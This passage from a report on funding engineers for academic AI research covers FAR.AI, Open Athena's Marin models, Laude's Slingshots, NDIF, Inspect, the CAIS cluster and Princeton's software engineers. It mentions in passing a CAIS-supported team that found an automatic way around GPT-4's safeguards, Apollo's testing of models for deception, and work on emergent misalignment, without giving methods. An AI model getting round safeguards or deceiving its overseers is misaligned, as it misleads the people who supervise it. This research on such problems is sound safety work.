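The most convincing explanation for this change is that FAR's main clients were its own leaders. When Gleave finished the doctorate and became FAR.AI's full-time chief executive, research that had been support for a Berkeley student became in-house research, even if nobody changed what they were working on. FAR also already employed the engineers, managed them and chose their projects. It lacked only someone to lead the research, and it could hire that person too. BERI was under less pressure to change in this way, because its contractors worked on whatever the lab wanted and it had no research team of its own. The two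 organisations have stayed close, and BERI's director, Sawyer Bernath, is the treasurer of FAR.AI's board.

### What outside academics lost and gained

Academics lost the prospect of borrowing an engineer who came with a manager. Few had ever used the service, since the only outside labs FAR named at its launch were the two trying it out. They mostly lost what the service might have become if it had grown as fast as the institute did. FAR.AI also now competes with academic labs for engineers. It has advertised permanent research engineering jobs at $100,000 to $190,000 a year, with more senior colleagues to learn from than most labs can offer. Some of its staff might otherwise have worked at universities, though many would more likely have gone to companies.

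Academics can use FAR.AI's published results and code, and some can collaborate with its researchers. They can also meet potential collaborators at its workshops. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations attended the July workshop. Academics whose students want research experience may benefit from the fellowships FAR.AI announced in January 2026, for at least 20 people a year.

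FAR.AI's grants are the most valuable replacement for its original service. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI's description of its grants programme, Open Philanthropy provided $12 million for grants to academics and independent researchers. The first grant listed went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems in games such as chess and Go. At the illustrative $125,000 a year used earlier for a BERI engineer, $12 million would pay for 96 person-years, or nearly five years' work by a technical staff the size of FAR.AI's in July 2026. This is far more than the original service could have supplied, and the researcher keeps control of the project.

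But FAR.AI had little capacity to evaluate applications, so it considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, although it planned to open some grants to public competition. An unknown researcher with an unusual idea, the kind of person Gleave had in mind in 2022, is unlikely to be nominated. A professor who does get a grant still has to find an engineer, supervise the work and persuade the university to create a post.

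## Non-profit engineers inside university AI labs: Open Athena and the Laude Institute

Open Athena and the Laude Institute are non-profits that lend engineers to university AI projects, so a professor can get help without creating a post or recruiting for it. Open Athena assigns engineers to a few large projects, often for a year or more, while Laude helps dozens of teams for shorter periods. Both support AI research in general, and very little of their work concerns safety. They are still useful precedents because they have lent engineers to outside academics on a larger scale than FAR.AI did before it turned to its own research.

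### What Open Athena offers a lab

David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks founded Open Athena in 2024. Hammerbacher, its chief executive, built Facebook's data team and co-founded the software company Cloudera, according to ARC's notice for his July 2026 talk in London. He also spent six years as an assistant professor running a cancer research lab, so he has seen the shortage of engineers from the academic side.

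Open Athena provides engineers, compute and project coordination, and its partner lab provides the questions, data and scientific knowledge. Together they build large models and release them openly. Open Athena's partners have included a Cornell group with a model for analyzing plant DNA and an MIT group with one for designing proteins.

Jesse Rusak, an engineer in the Boston office, first looked for this kind of work at universities. He told Bushwick (2026), in *Meet our team*, that the labs and support groups he talked to were underfunded, lacked GPUs and belonged to institutions that did not value software engineering. At most of them he would have been the only software engineer. At Open Athena, he and a colleague have spent over a year working with labs at New York University and MIT on a model that predicts the ocean's behaviour over decades. His day includes group meetings, messages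 that the labs' graduate students sent late the night before, and a lot of code review. He also co-leads an internal team developing software for all of Open Athena's scientific projects. Rusak is therefore embedded in labs but still has engineering colleagues, which BERI could not offer the person it wanted for Amherst.

Open Athena's description of its offer lists no criteria for choosing labs. For its largest project, Hammerbacher approached the researchers himself. In Britain, a government funding agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), now makes part of the choice, because Open Athena (2026) announced in September that its engineers would work with research teams ARIA already funds. A professor whom Open Athena hasn't approached and ARIA doesn't fund may have no obvious way to get the engineers' help.

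Open Athena's cash funding is also hard to trace. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena thanks the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori for a gift of compute, but gives no budget or list of donors. The founders probably pay at least some of the salaries, since Siegel is the chairman and Hammerbacher funds other non-profits through a family office.

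### Marin's summer with one engineer

Open Athena's largest project is Marin, which trains language models in public. David Hall and Percy Liang, a computer science professor, started it at Stanford in 2024. Outsiders can follow each experiment while it runs, and Marin releases its code, data and failed attempts along with the finished models.

In June 2025 Marin began training a 32-billion-parameter model, just as its students were graduating or leaving for internships. One full-time research engineer remained, and a few doctoral students advised when they had time. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), an article by the Marin team on Google's open-source blog, does not name the engineer, but Hall's later recollections suggest it was Hall.

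A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are and should fall fairly smoothly during training. In this run the loss kept spiking, though it recovered quickly at first. Outsiders watching disagreed about how much the spikes mattered, and some told the team the run was doomed.

According to Marin's technical retrospective, the team first limited how far any one batch of text could change the model, tightening an existing limit at about 56,000 steps and adding a second filter at about 72,000. Somebody then accidentally switched that filter off for several thousand steps, which may have made the spikes worse. By step 80,000 the spikes were unavoidable. The team rebuilt the record of past updates kept by the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), then tried a different optimizer. Each attempt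 worked for a while before the run became unstable again.

The cause seemed to be attention, the part of the model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention compares two vectors, a query q and a key k, and computes a score, q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If the numbers in q and k grow during training, the scores can become extreme. QK-Norm rescales both vectors to a standard size before the score is computed. The team took the model from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, and resumed training. The loss rose briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had been stable without it.

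Another problem appeared in the final phase, the "cooldown", when developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model and give it better data. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The training data contained questions from the test. The team had already changed its software to remove them, but the cluster was still using an older stored copy. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these were in a different format from the standard test, and the model did worse on the standard format. If the formats had matched, the score would probably have looked excellent and nobody would have had reason to investigate.

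The training loss also shifted abruptly near step 190,000, although the loss on held-out text did not. The team traced this to how it shuffled the data. To choose example number x from a dataset of N examples, the software computed (ax + b) mod N, with a and b fixed. This picks every example exactly once, but if a is small, neighbouring examples end up together in training. The team replaced the formula with one that mixes better, cleaned the mathematics data and repeated the whole cooldown, which took another 1.07 trillion tokens. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

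The finished model had trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens. It beat Olmo 2 32B on 32 of 42 tasks and Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24. Olmo 2 had until then been the best model with fully public code and data. On a narrower set of 19 tasks, the new model averaged 65.2, against 63.2 for Olmo 2 and 68.1 for Qwen 2.5 32B, a Chinese model whose training data is not public. It was weak at mathematics. The Marin team ran these comparisons itself, but all the models are available, so anyone can check the results.

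### What the engineer did and what was already there

The training depended on chips that Google donated through its TPU Research Cloud programme (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). The same training would have taken decades on four high-end GPUs, the number available to a typical academic in the survey that Allen and Taufer cite.

For about the first ninth of the run, Marin used chips that Google could reclaim at any moment, so the software had to cope with interruptions. Marin used Levanter, a training program from the same Stanford centre. Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* explains that Levanter could combine several groups of chips into one job and keep going when it lost a group. The run then moved to a reserved block of chips and stayed there, so the engineer could spend most of the summer on other Marin projects. Other people's engineering, some of it years old, had made this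 possible, so the count of one full-time engineer that summer, though accurate, greatly understates the labour behind the model. The training recipe came from Marin's smaller model, most of the text came from a public Nvidia dataset, and one of the attempted fixes was a tip from an outside researcher.

The engineer, with the students' advice, had to judge when the spikes had become intolerable, rule out the optimizer as the cause, and question a bad test score instead of accepting it. An inexperienced engineer with the same chips and software could easily have lost the run at step 80,000.

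The article on Google's blog presents the summer as proof that a small team can train serious models with good tools and reliable TPUs. Hall (2026) gives a less positive account in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, writing that the model "somehow limped across the finish line" and that one full-time person was not enough to look after a large run on improvised infrastructure. Hall's account is more credible because an article on Google's blog is unlikely to criticise Google's chips. However, Hall was by then also explaining why Marin had joined Open Athena, and so may have had reason to emphasise the difficulties.

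The 32B model is not really evidence for Open Athena's approach. Marin joined Open Athena around the end of that summer, so most of the work was done in something close to the baseline arrangement, with an engineer at the university working on a professor's project. Open Athena has to be judged by what happened after Marin joined.

### From a Stanford project to a ten-person lab

Hammerbacher offered to bring Marin into Open Athena and give it the resources to become "a real lab". Hall moved from Stanford to Open Athena, and within about a year Marin grew from one full-time person to ten. Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, while Liang remains a professor at Stanford.

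The larger team first worked to make training predictable. It trained a series of small models, called Delphi, and used them to forecast to within 0.2% the loss of models trained with 300 times as much compute. It also wrote software to schedule jobs on chips anywhere in the world. And it switched to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate compute (operations) |
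|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 129B (2026) | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Snowball (2026) | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The compute figures use the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. By this measure, the 535-billion-parameter run took only about twice as much compute as the 32B run, despite having almost 17 times as many parameters. The more important change was in how smoothly the runs went. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the two middle runs in the table finished within 1% of their forecast loss, with no spikes. The largest run finished its main training on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks ahead of schedule.

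Before the launch, the engineers spent a month running their 768 new Nvidia chips at full load and checking graphs for anything odd. They found a calculation error that appeared in about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps. A lone engineer also keeping a live run going would have had little time to look for it.

Hall missed most of these preparations, first on holiday and then for weeks with a tropical fever, and the project hardly slowed. A year earlier, Hall could not take a holiday without staying in touch. This is the best evidence in Marin's history for having a team rather than a single engineer, and it also shows how fragile the arrangement at Stanford had been. Stanford might have achieved the same with cash if it could have hired nine more engineers in a year, but Hall does not mention in the account whether anyone considered this.

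Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Marin's Snowball model still trails the best open-weight models of similar size by nine to fifteen months. Feuer also notes that Snowball was the first Marin model to which researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena contributed substantially, two years after the project began. Two of these researchers were at Berkeley and one was at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. Because Marin worked in public, many people had been able to watch and comment, but few had contributed.

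Marin's move resembles what happened at FAR.AI. Open Athena began by offering to help academics, and now employs the staff of its largest project and controls much of that project's compute. It also develops models of DNA and proteins on Marin's software. Gonzalo Benegas, who works on the DNA model, studied the same subject in academia before leaving. In a November 2026 interview for Bushwick's *Meet Our Team* series, he said that Open Athena can share results faster because peer-reviewed papers are not its main target. That suits engineers better than doctoral students, who still need the papers. But because Marin works in the open, Stanford and everyone else can keep using what its engineers build, whoever employs them.

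### Laude's Slingshots

The Laude Institute gives smaller and quicker help. Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, launched it with several others in 2025 and pledged $100 million, as BusinessGhana's *Databricks Perplexity co founder pledges 100M on new fund for AI researchers* reports. Researchers can apply to its Slingshots programme at any time by describing their work and what they need to take it further. Successful applicants get help immediately, which can include money, compute, an embedded engineer and advice on turning research code into a usable product.

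In return, they have to release the work. Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025) allowed them to do this through an open-source project, a startup or some other product. Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // TWO* (2026) lists open source as the only requirement. The first two batches had 15 and 14 projects, and Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // THREE* (2026) added 13, for a total of 42 in under eight months. The announcements do not break down the help by project, so it is unclear how many teams got an engineer.

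Wolter and Veeramacheneni documented research code that strangers cannot easily install. The condition addresses this problem by giving researchers a reason to finish the software, and an engineer may do the tedious part. It does not provide for maintenance after the help ends, though a project may become popular enough to attract other support.

Laude's choices also reflect its founders' background in software companies. Konwinski co-founded a for-profit venture fund as well, whose investors include more than 50 leading researchers. Bak-Coleman's *Oh Laude-y!* (2026) criticises Laude's larger programme, Moonshots, for running science like a startup accelerator and favouring topics that industry prefers. In Moonshots, eight teams with $250,000 each compete for $10 million, and the US National Science Foundation has put $17.25 million into the programme. Slingshots are much smaller but lean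 towards similar topics, and many of the projects are tools for building, testing or speeding up AI agents.

### Terminal-Bench, from idea to adoption

The first Slingshot was Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that tests how well AI agents can work in a terminal, where users control a computer by typing commands. Mike Merrill of Stanford led it with Alex Shaw, an engineer on Laude's own staff, and Konwinski was one of two advisers. Laude says Terminal-Bench went from an idea to an industry standard in 126 days. AI News reports that Anthropic cited it within days of releasing Claude 4, in 2025, which is good evidence of early adoption.

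Shaw and others then built Harbor, a more general framework for testing and improving agents, which joined the second batch. The third batch included a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific computing, with tasks written by specialists. Open Athena's engineers used Harbor as one of the starting points for Snowball's post-training software, so at least one other organisation has built on the work as Laude intended.

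Terminal-Bench is weaker evidence for lending engineers to outside labs because Laude's employee co-led the project from early on and Laude's founder advised it, much as FAR's own leaders were among FAR's main clients. A professor who borrows an engineer for a few months is unlikely to get the same commitment. The other Slingshots are hard to judge because the first batch, by Laude's own account, included the people behind some of the most closely watched projects in AI, who might well have succeeded without Laude's help.

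### How much of this is safety research

None of the Open Athena projects described here is a safety project. Marin's 32B model has not been tuned or evaluated for safety, according to its model card. Marin could still be useful to safety researchers, because they can inspect the data and the intermediate versions of a model to find out when a behaviour emerged, which they cannot do when a developer releases only the final weights.

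Among the 42 Slingshots, the closest to safety is StringSight, a Berkeley tool that looks for patterns in records of what AI models have done. It could help researchers notice misbehaviour they had not thought to test for. Jacob Steinhardt, whose lab was also one of FAR's first two outside partners, is a co-author. Other Slingshots may trouble safety researchers. For example, a Stanford project in the first batch trains language models to come up with research ideas, carry them out and learn from the results.

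A safety group could apply for a Slingshot, since the programme is open to computer science researchers generally. The open-source condition would suit most safety groups, including those that already publish their code, like the one at ETH Zürich. It would be awkward for a group that had found a new way to break the safeguards on widely used models and wanted to withhold the details until the companies had fixed the problem.

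## Tools and computing shared by many researchers

A funder can pay engineers to build a tool or run a service that any group can use, instead of lending them to one group after another. Marin releases its software openly, so other groups already benefit from it. An engineer embedded in a lab for a year might help a dozen people, while one who spends the year on a popular tool might help hundreds. But those hundreds of people want different things, and the engineer has never seen most of their experiments.

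Safety researchers can use a service for studying the internals of large models, a government institute's software for testing models, and a non-profit's computing cluster. All three are closer to safety research than most of what Open Athena and Laude support.

### NDIF: experiments on a model that someone else hosts

Researchers study how a language model works by reading the numbers it computes at each layer and changing some of them to see what happens. This requires an open model and the hardware to run it. The largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) takes up 810 gigabytes, so a group would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips just to load it.

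*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers. In about 61% of those published since February 2023, the largest open model studied scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Some researchers choose small models because they are easier to understand, so the engineering difficulty of using larger models is probably only part of the reason.

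The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps large open models loaded on shared chips. Researchers experiment on them over the internet with a Python library called NNsight. In one example, they force three neurons halfway through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a fixed value. This reverses the meaning of the output, so that the model writes "lie" where it would have written "truth". Run remotely, such a request goes through five steps:

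1. The researcher writes the experiment in ordinary Python inside a marked block of code. One line sets the three neurons to 10, and another marks the model's output as a value to keep.
2. NNsight records these operations without running them. The record, called an intervention graph, lists each operation and the places where it reads a value from the model or writes one back. The graph cannot contain a loop. An experiment therefore cannot read a value at layer 20 and use it to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the value at layer 20 depends on layer 10.
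3. When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF forwards the request to the chips that hold the chosen model. If the model is spread over many chips, each one receives the whole graph but applies it to its own share of the parameters. The model runs with the researcher's operations inserted between its own.
5. NDIF gathers the values the researcher asked to keep and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads them. The rest of the program then continues as if the model had run locally.

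Because the experiment leaves the original model unchanged, many people can share one loaded copy. Anthropic's internal equivalent, Garçon, lets researchers run any code, but each researcher then needs a separate copy of the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a conventional cluster on models of up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster rose almost in proportion to the model's size, whereas NDIF had loaded the models in advance. NDIF was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. The comparison included loading and running times, but not the time users wait when many want the same model.

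Northeastern University (2024) announced in May 2024 that the NSF had given it $9 million for NDIF. At the illustrative $125,000 a year used earlier for an engineer, that would pay for 72 person-years if all of it went on engineers. The $9 million does not cover the chips. They belong to DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Little public information exists on how many engineers run NDIF or how many researchers use it, so the cost per user is hard to estimate.

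The team at Northeastern decides what to build. Its senior member, David Bau, also does interpretability research, which should keep the tool close to what that field needs. Users get help from tutorials and a Discord chat server. The award record on HigherGov, a database of government grants, also describes training through a network of 63 universities and colleges, partly so that these institutions have their own experts. NDIF's planners evidently thought that users of a remote service would also need someone nearby who understood it.

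Researchers cannot use NDIF on closed models such as Claude unless the developers adopt the system. NDIF's code is open, and NNsight can run on a researcher's own machine. If the grant ended, a group working with a small model could therefore continue almost as before, but one that relied on NDIF for the 405-billion-parameter model would have to find chips and someone to run them.

### Inspect and the people who look after its tests

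The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released Inspect in 2024 as an open-source framework for testing AI models, and now develops it with Meridian Labs. According to the *Inspect* documentation, each test has three parts. The dataset contains questions and their correct answers, or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by asking it directly or by letting it work as an agent over many steps. The scorer grades the result.

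An older edition of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation includes a test of whether models can keep track of what people believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model must work out where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its answer. The scorer uses a model to check whether the final answer matches the correct one, "pantry". A researcher who wants to know whether the self-criticism helps can remove that step and run the test again without changing the questions or the scorer.

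This saves a lot of programming, but a researcher still has to understand the settings. For example, Inspect's standard scorer for factual answers uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the researcher chooses another grader.

Most of the ready-made tests are in a separate collection, Inspect Evals, which a different team runs. Jay, its head of technology and standards, conceded that the structure "is pretty confusing". Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* says the Institute launched the collection in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection has grown from dozens of tests to over 200.

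*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia first ran the repository. The maintainers chose which published tests to add, preferring well-cited ones that leading models still did poorly on and that filled gaps in the collection. Volunteers worked in groups of five to ten under one manager and had five weeks to rewrite a test for Inspect. They then ran it on a leading model and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common because the original papers had left out details such as the model's exact settings. To save money, volunteers often checked only a random 10–20% of the questions or stopped after spending $100, so they could miss rare faults.

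The maintainers also worked out statistical methods that few students would have time to develop. A model's answer to the same question can vary, so researchers must decide how many times to ask it. Abbas and colleagues ask 100 questions ten times each and calculate two variances. E[σᵢ²] is the average variation among repeated answers to the same question, and Var(x̄) is the variation in average score between questions. With K repeats, the first contributes E[σᵢ²]/K to the uncertainty, and once this is much smaller than Var(x̄), further repeats add little precision. If the two variances were 0.10 and 0.15, ten repeats would reduce the first one's contribution to 0.01.

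All this depended on very few people. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Its £53,000 contract with the Institute for September to November covered the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, though it had asked for 3. Arcadia estimated that handling most contributions and bug reports within its target times would take at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week, and it expected to have fewer than 45.

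Staff at the Institute and its American counterpart had already complained about the tests. Some crashed, and others ran with badly configured tools and produced wrong scores without warning. Users therefore rechecked the tests themselves, which is the duplicated work that a shared collection is supposed to prevent. Arcadia was asking for money, so it had a reason to emphasise the problems, but it is unlikely to have invented complaints about its own product.

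Donors supplied the $50,000. Two of them, Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, said that a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn thought the work deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. No single user has much reason to pay for a repair, because every user benefits from it. Even the Institute, which relied on the tests in its own work, had bought less maintenance than Arcadia thought necessary.

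By November 2026 another London non-profit, Generality Labs, was maintaining the collection, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026). Generality Labs accepts code only from contributors it has already approved. Anyone else can report a fault or list a test they host elsewhere. This spares the maintainers from reviewing strangers' code, but an academic who lists a test that way presumably has to maintain it, often long after the student who wrote it has left.

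Users of Inspect itself seem to have had better support. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it often got good answers to complicated questions within hours, and that the developers added many features by the next morning. But Apollo was an unusually valuable user with needs close to the Institute's own, so a doctoral student with an odd request might have waited longer.

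### What the Alignment Project offered besides money

The Institute has supported academics more directly through the Alignment Project, an international fund it launched in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 succeeded. The fund totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million but had no influence over the selection, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

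Each shortlisted applicant worked for four weeks with a "Research Sponsor", who helped improve the proposal before a separate panel judged it. Winners could then get computing credits and an expert to discuss the research with. The UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits for the fund. The expert might help spot flaws in an experiment's design, but the offer did not include an engineer to build experiments.

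Winners could spend the cash on an engineer's salary, so the fund was close to the baseline of a simple grant. It had the same weaknesses, some of them more severe. Projects lasted one year by default, a third as long as a typical research grant, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says the fund paid monthly in arrears, so the university had to cover the salary first. However, many projects were in fields such as mathematics and economics and may not have needed an engineer.

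The UK AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that the next round would open that summer. By August, applications were closed, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The Institute considered a similar programme unlikely that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

An older scheme came closer to lending researchers to academics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Academic Engagement* describes joint projects of four to six months between academics and the Institute's researchers, including one with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The two sides agreed on a topic that interested both, so an academic could get skilled help only with a question the Institute also wanted to answer.

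### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, has lent academics computing time for free. Its cluster once had 256 A100s, Nvidia GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. By December 2025, the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster* listed only 80, on ten Oracle cloud servers. That is still 20 times the four GPUs a typical academic has, but the cluster's users have to share the 80.

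The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has named 16 professors among the users of its cluster, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zürich. They include Bo Li, who used it for the DecodingTrust benchmark. Bau's group at Northeastern also used the cluster, and another team used it to find an automatic way around the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. In its 2024 review, CAIS counted 77 papers that the cluster had supported that year. This is more evidence of use than NDIF has published, but it does not show how many of the papers the researchers could have written with other chips. CAIS's list of supported papers also includes several by its own director, Dan Hendrycks.

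The *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* require staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) to approve each project in advance, but the principal investigator (PI) can add up to four collaborators without further permission. Access lasts for one or two four-month periods. The PI has to report on progress at reviews in February, June and October, which CAIS timed to follow the main conference deadlines. There is no limit on total GPU time, but a job has to finish within 48 hours unless staff make an exception, and jobs that need many GPUs get lower priority.

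CAIS also requires projects to be about safety, and it excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. This prevents researchers from using a safety budget for ordinary AI research, but the two can be hard to tell apart. A method that makes a model reason more accurately, for example, might both reduce dangerous mistakes and make the model more capable in general.

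Users get help through a Slack channel and by email. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also employs research engineers, but its job advertisement *Research Engineer*, which offers $140,000 to $200,000 a year, describes them as running experiments with CAIS's own researchers and outside partners. An academic would probably have to become one of those partners to get an engineer's time.

The cluster has become harder to join. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) closed its general application form, and in 2025 it was taking new outside applications only from researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The cluster was still running in July 2026, when CAIS's *Getting Started* advised new users to have their PI contact an administrator. If CAIS stopped paying for the chips, users would keep their results and code but would need another cluster to run more experiments.

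### How far shared tools would have helped at ETH Zürich

If the ETH group had used all three for its experiment on emergent misalignment, Inspect could have handled much of the testing, including sending millions of questions to the models and passing the answers to the graders. CAIS's chips might have let the group repeat its training runs with different random seeds. NDIF would have helped least, because it shares copies of models it has chosen, and the group needed 104 altered versions of its own.

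The group would still have had to clean its data, deal with each model's chat format, catch the flaw in its grading and check its most surprising result. These problems were specific to one experiment, so nobody could have solved them in advance for everyone. An embedded engineer is most useful for work like this.

For tasks that many groups share, a common tool can be far cheaper. Arcadia expected a budget of £90,000 to pay for about three full-time staff for three months, or roughly £120,000 per person-year. Three staff provide 36 months of work a year, which their tool would recoup if it saved 18 groups two months of engineering each. A widely used tool should easily save more than that, unless its users have to check everything again. But Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a shared test could affect everyone who uses it, whereas an embedded engineer's bug may spoil only one paper.

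Cash grants to individual labs would probably not have produced Inspect or NDIF, because no single lab benefits enough to justify paying for the whole tool. BERI or FAR.AI would have a weaker case for central funding of an engineer who works for one group. The argument for funding shared tools centrally applies equally to maintenance, which funders seem to find less attractive than building the first version.

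A funder can also combine the two approaches by paying an engineer to add features that particular researchers need to a shared tool. A progress report on Manifund describes an engineer who spent seven months doing this for Inspect, funded by donors. The maintainers accepted 56 of the engineer's changes, including support for more kinds of AI agent and a way to correct scores after a test. An engineer embedded in a lab could also add the features its experiment needed to a shared tool, if the PI allowed time to make the code usable by people outside the lab.

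## Teams employed by the university: Princeton and Harvard's Kempner Institute

A university can also employ a team of engineers itself and share them among its labs. Most such teams call their members research software engineers (RSEs), a title that dates from March 2012. Hettrick (2016), in *A not-so-brief history of Research Software Engineers*, recalls that a small group met in Oxford that month during a workshop of the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that promotes better research software. The group asked why academia had no career for software developers, and decided that these people first needed a name. The institute later found about 400 software jobs among 10,000 academic job advertisements, under almost 200 different titles.

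The same year, five members of the group (Baxter, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2012) argued in *The Research Software Engineer* that contract programmers usually fail in academia because they don't know enough about research. They said that people who know both research and software need at least a decade of training, and then leave because universities promote on publications and offer them nothing above a postdoctoral post. They were campaigning for a new profession and gave no figures on how contractors perform. Still, if they were right, BERI's two-month trials were a poor way to find a good research engineer.

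Paying for these engineers remained a problem. Few research groups could keep one busy full-time, so University College London set up a central group that researchers could hire from as needed. Manchester, Sheffield, Bristol and Southampton followed. Two researchers with national fellowships founded Sheffield's group in 2016, and it has since grown to 13 members, according to the University of Sheffield's *Call for Proposal* (2025). The Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Engineers* counts around 40 groups across the UK. A central group also helps engineers' careers, because a team of ten or fifteen needs some senior engineers, which gives its members positions to be promoted to.

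### Princeton's partnerships

Princeton created its first research software engineer post in 2016. Its central group started that December with one manager and one engineer, initially to adapt researchers' programs to new kinds of supercomputer. *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (Cosden, Holtz and Bretheim, 2026) reports 14 engineers in late 2022 and 36 in 2026. The 36 work in 23 academic units under four directors. Ian Cosden, the senior director, has led the group throughout, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from him.

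Princeton's engineers belong to a central team, but each is embedded for years with a "partner", which can be a department, a research centre or a single PI. According to Cosden (2022), in *An RSE Group Model*, the partner sets the engineer's priorities and gets about 85% of the engineer's time. The other 15% goes to training, group meetings and reviewing colleagues' code. A few engineers also occasionally spend one to three days working together on a hard problem from one of the projects. A lab's only engineer therefore has colleagues to learn from, as at Open Athena.

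In 2018 the university and the partner each paid half the cost. The Society of Research Software Engineering's *Princeton University* (2018) reports that the group had four projects under way and room for a fifth. Cosden expected two or three departments to bid for the opening, and six did. The bids were only letters of intent, but they are better evidence of demand than praise for a free service, because the departments knew they would have to pay half.

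By 2022 the terms had become more flexible, and Princeton had two funding models:

- **Co-funding.** The partner pays part of the cost, typically between nothing and half, for one to three years, and the university pays the rest. The engineer reports to one of the group's directors and is a permanent employee. If the partnership ends, the group looks for another partner.
- **Full partner funding.** The partner pays the whole cost and formally employs the engineer, who joins the central group on the same terms as everyone else. The partner and the group supervise the engineer together. The post may end when the partner's money does.

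A partner who pays half the cost of an engineer gets 85% of the engineer's time, which works out to about 59 cents for each dollar's worth of work. Even a partner who pays the full cost gets help with hiring and managing the engineer, which a cash grant would not provide and which takes more time than most researchers can spare. Cosden says this help is a major reason why fully funded engineers join the group.

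Professors compete for the co-funded places. An applicant writes a one-page letter of intent, attends a meeting about what the group is looking for, and then submits a proposal of up to three pages. Cosden noticed that the proposals improved after the group introduced the letters and meetings. A committee of faculty members judges whether software could make a real difference to the research, whether the work needs an engineer's skills, and whether the goals are clear and achievable. It gives less weight to other benefits, such as training students or making the code easier to maintain. Princeton University's *RSE24* (2024), a later call for proposals, encouraged applicants to share the cost but did not require it. That is fairer to poorer departments, but a large number of applications is now weaker evidence of how much researchers value the help.

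When the partner is a department, its professors have to compete for the engineer's time. The department asks them for short project descriptions at regular intervals. The engineer and a director meet each applicant to estimate the work, then choose projects with the head of the department. The engineer's interests and skills count in the decision, which is unusual among the arrangements described so far. A lab with its own engineer doesn't need this selection process. A chosen project usually gets part of the engineer's time for six to nine months.

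Cosden believes that long partnerships are worthwhile because engineers can contribute much more after one or two years with the same partner. But these partnerships also create the group's two main weaknesses. An engineer who would suit another partner better can rarely move, and when an engineer leaves, the project may stop completely until the group has hired and trained a replacement. Central management did not remove this second risk, because the colleagues who review an engineer's code are busy in other labs and would need months to learn the research.

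None of the group's work is described as AI safety, but some of it is similar. Princeton University's *Research Software Engineer I* (2025) is the group's advertisement for an engineer to join an initiative on natural and artificial minds. One of the initiative's main projects is called "Explanation and Intelligibility". The engineer would maintain shared software for training, fine-tuning and analysing large AI models, which is work a safety lab might also want done. The job was for only three years, so it offered no more security than a typical grant.

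### A career ladder to keep engineers

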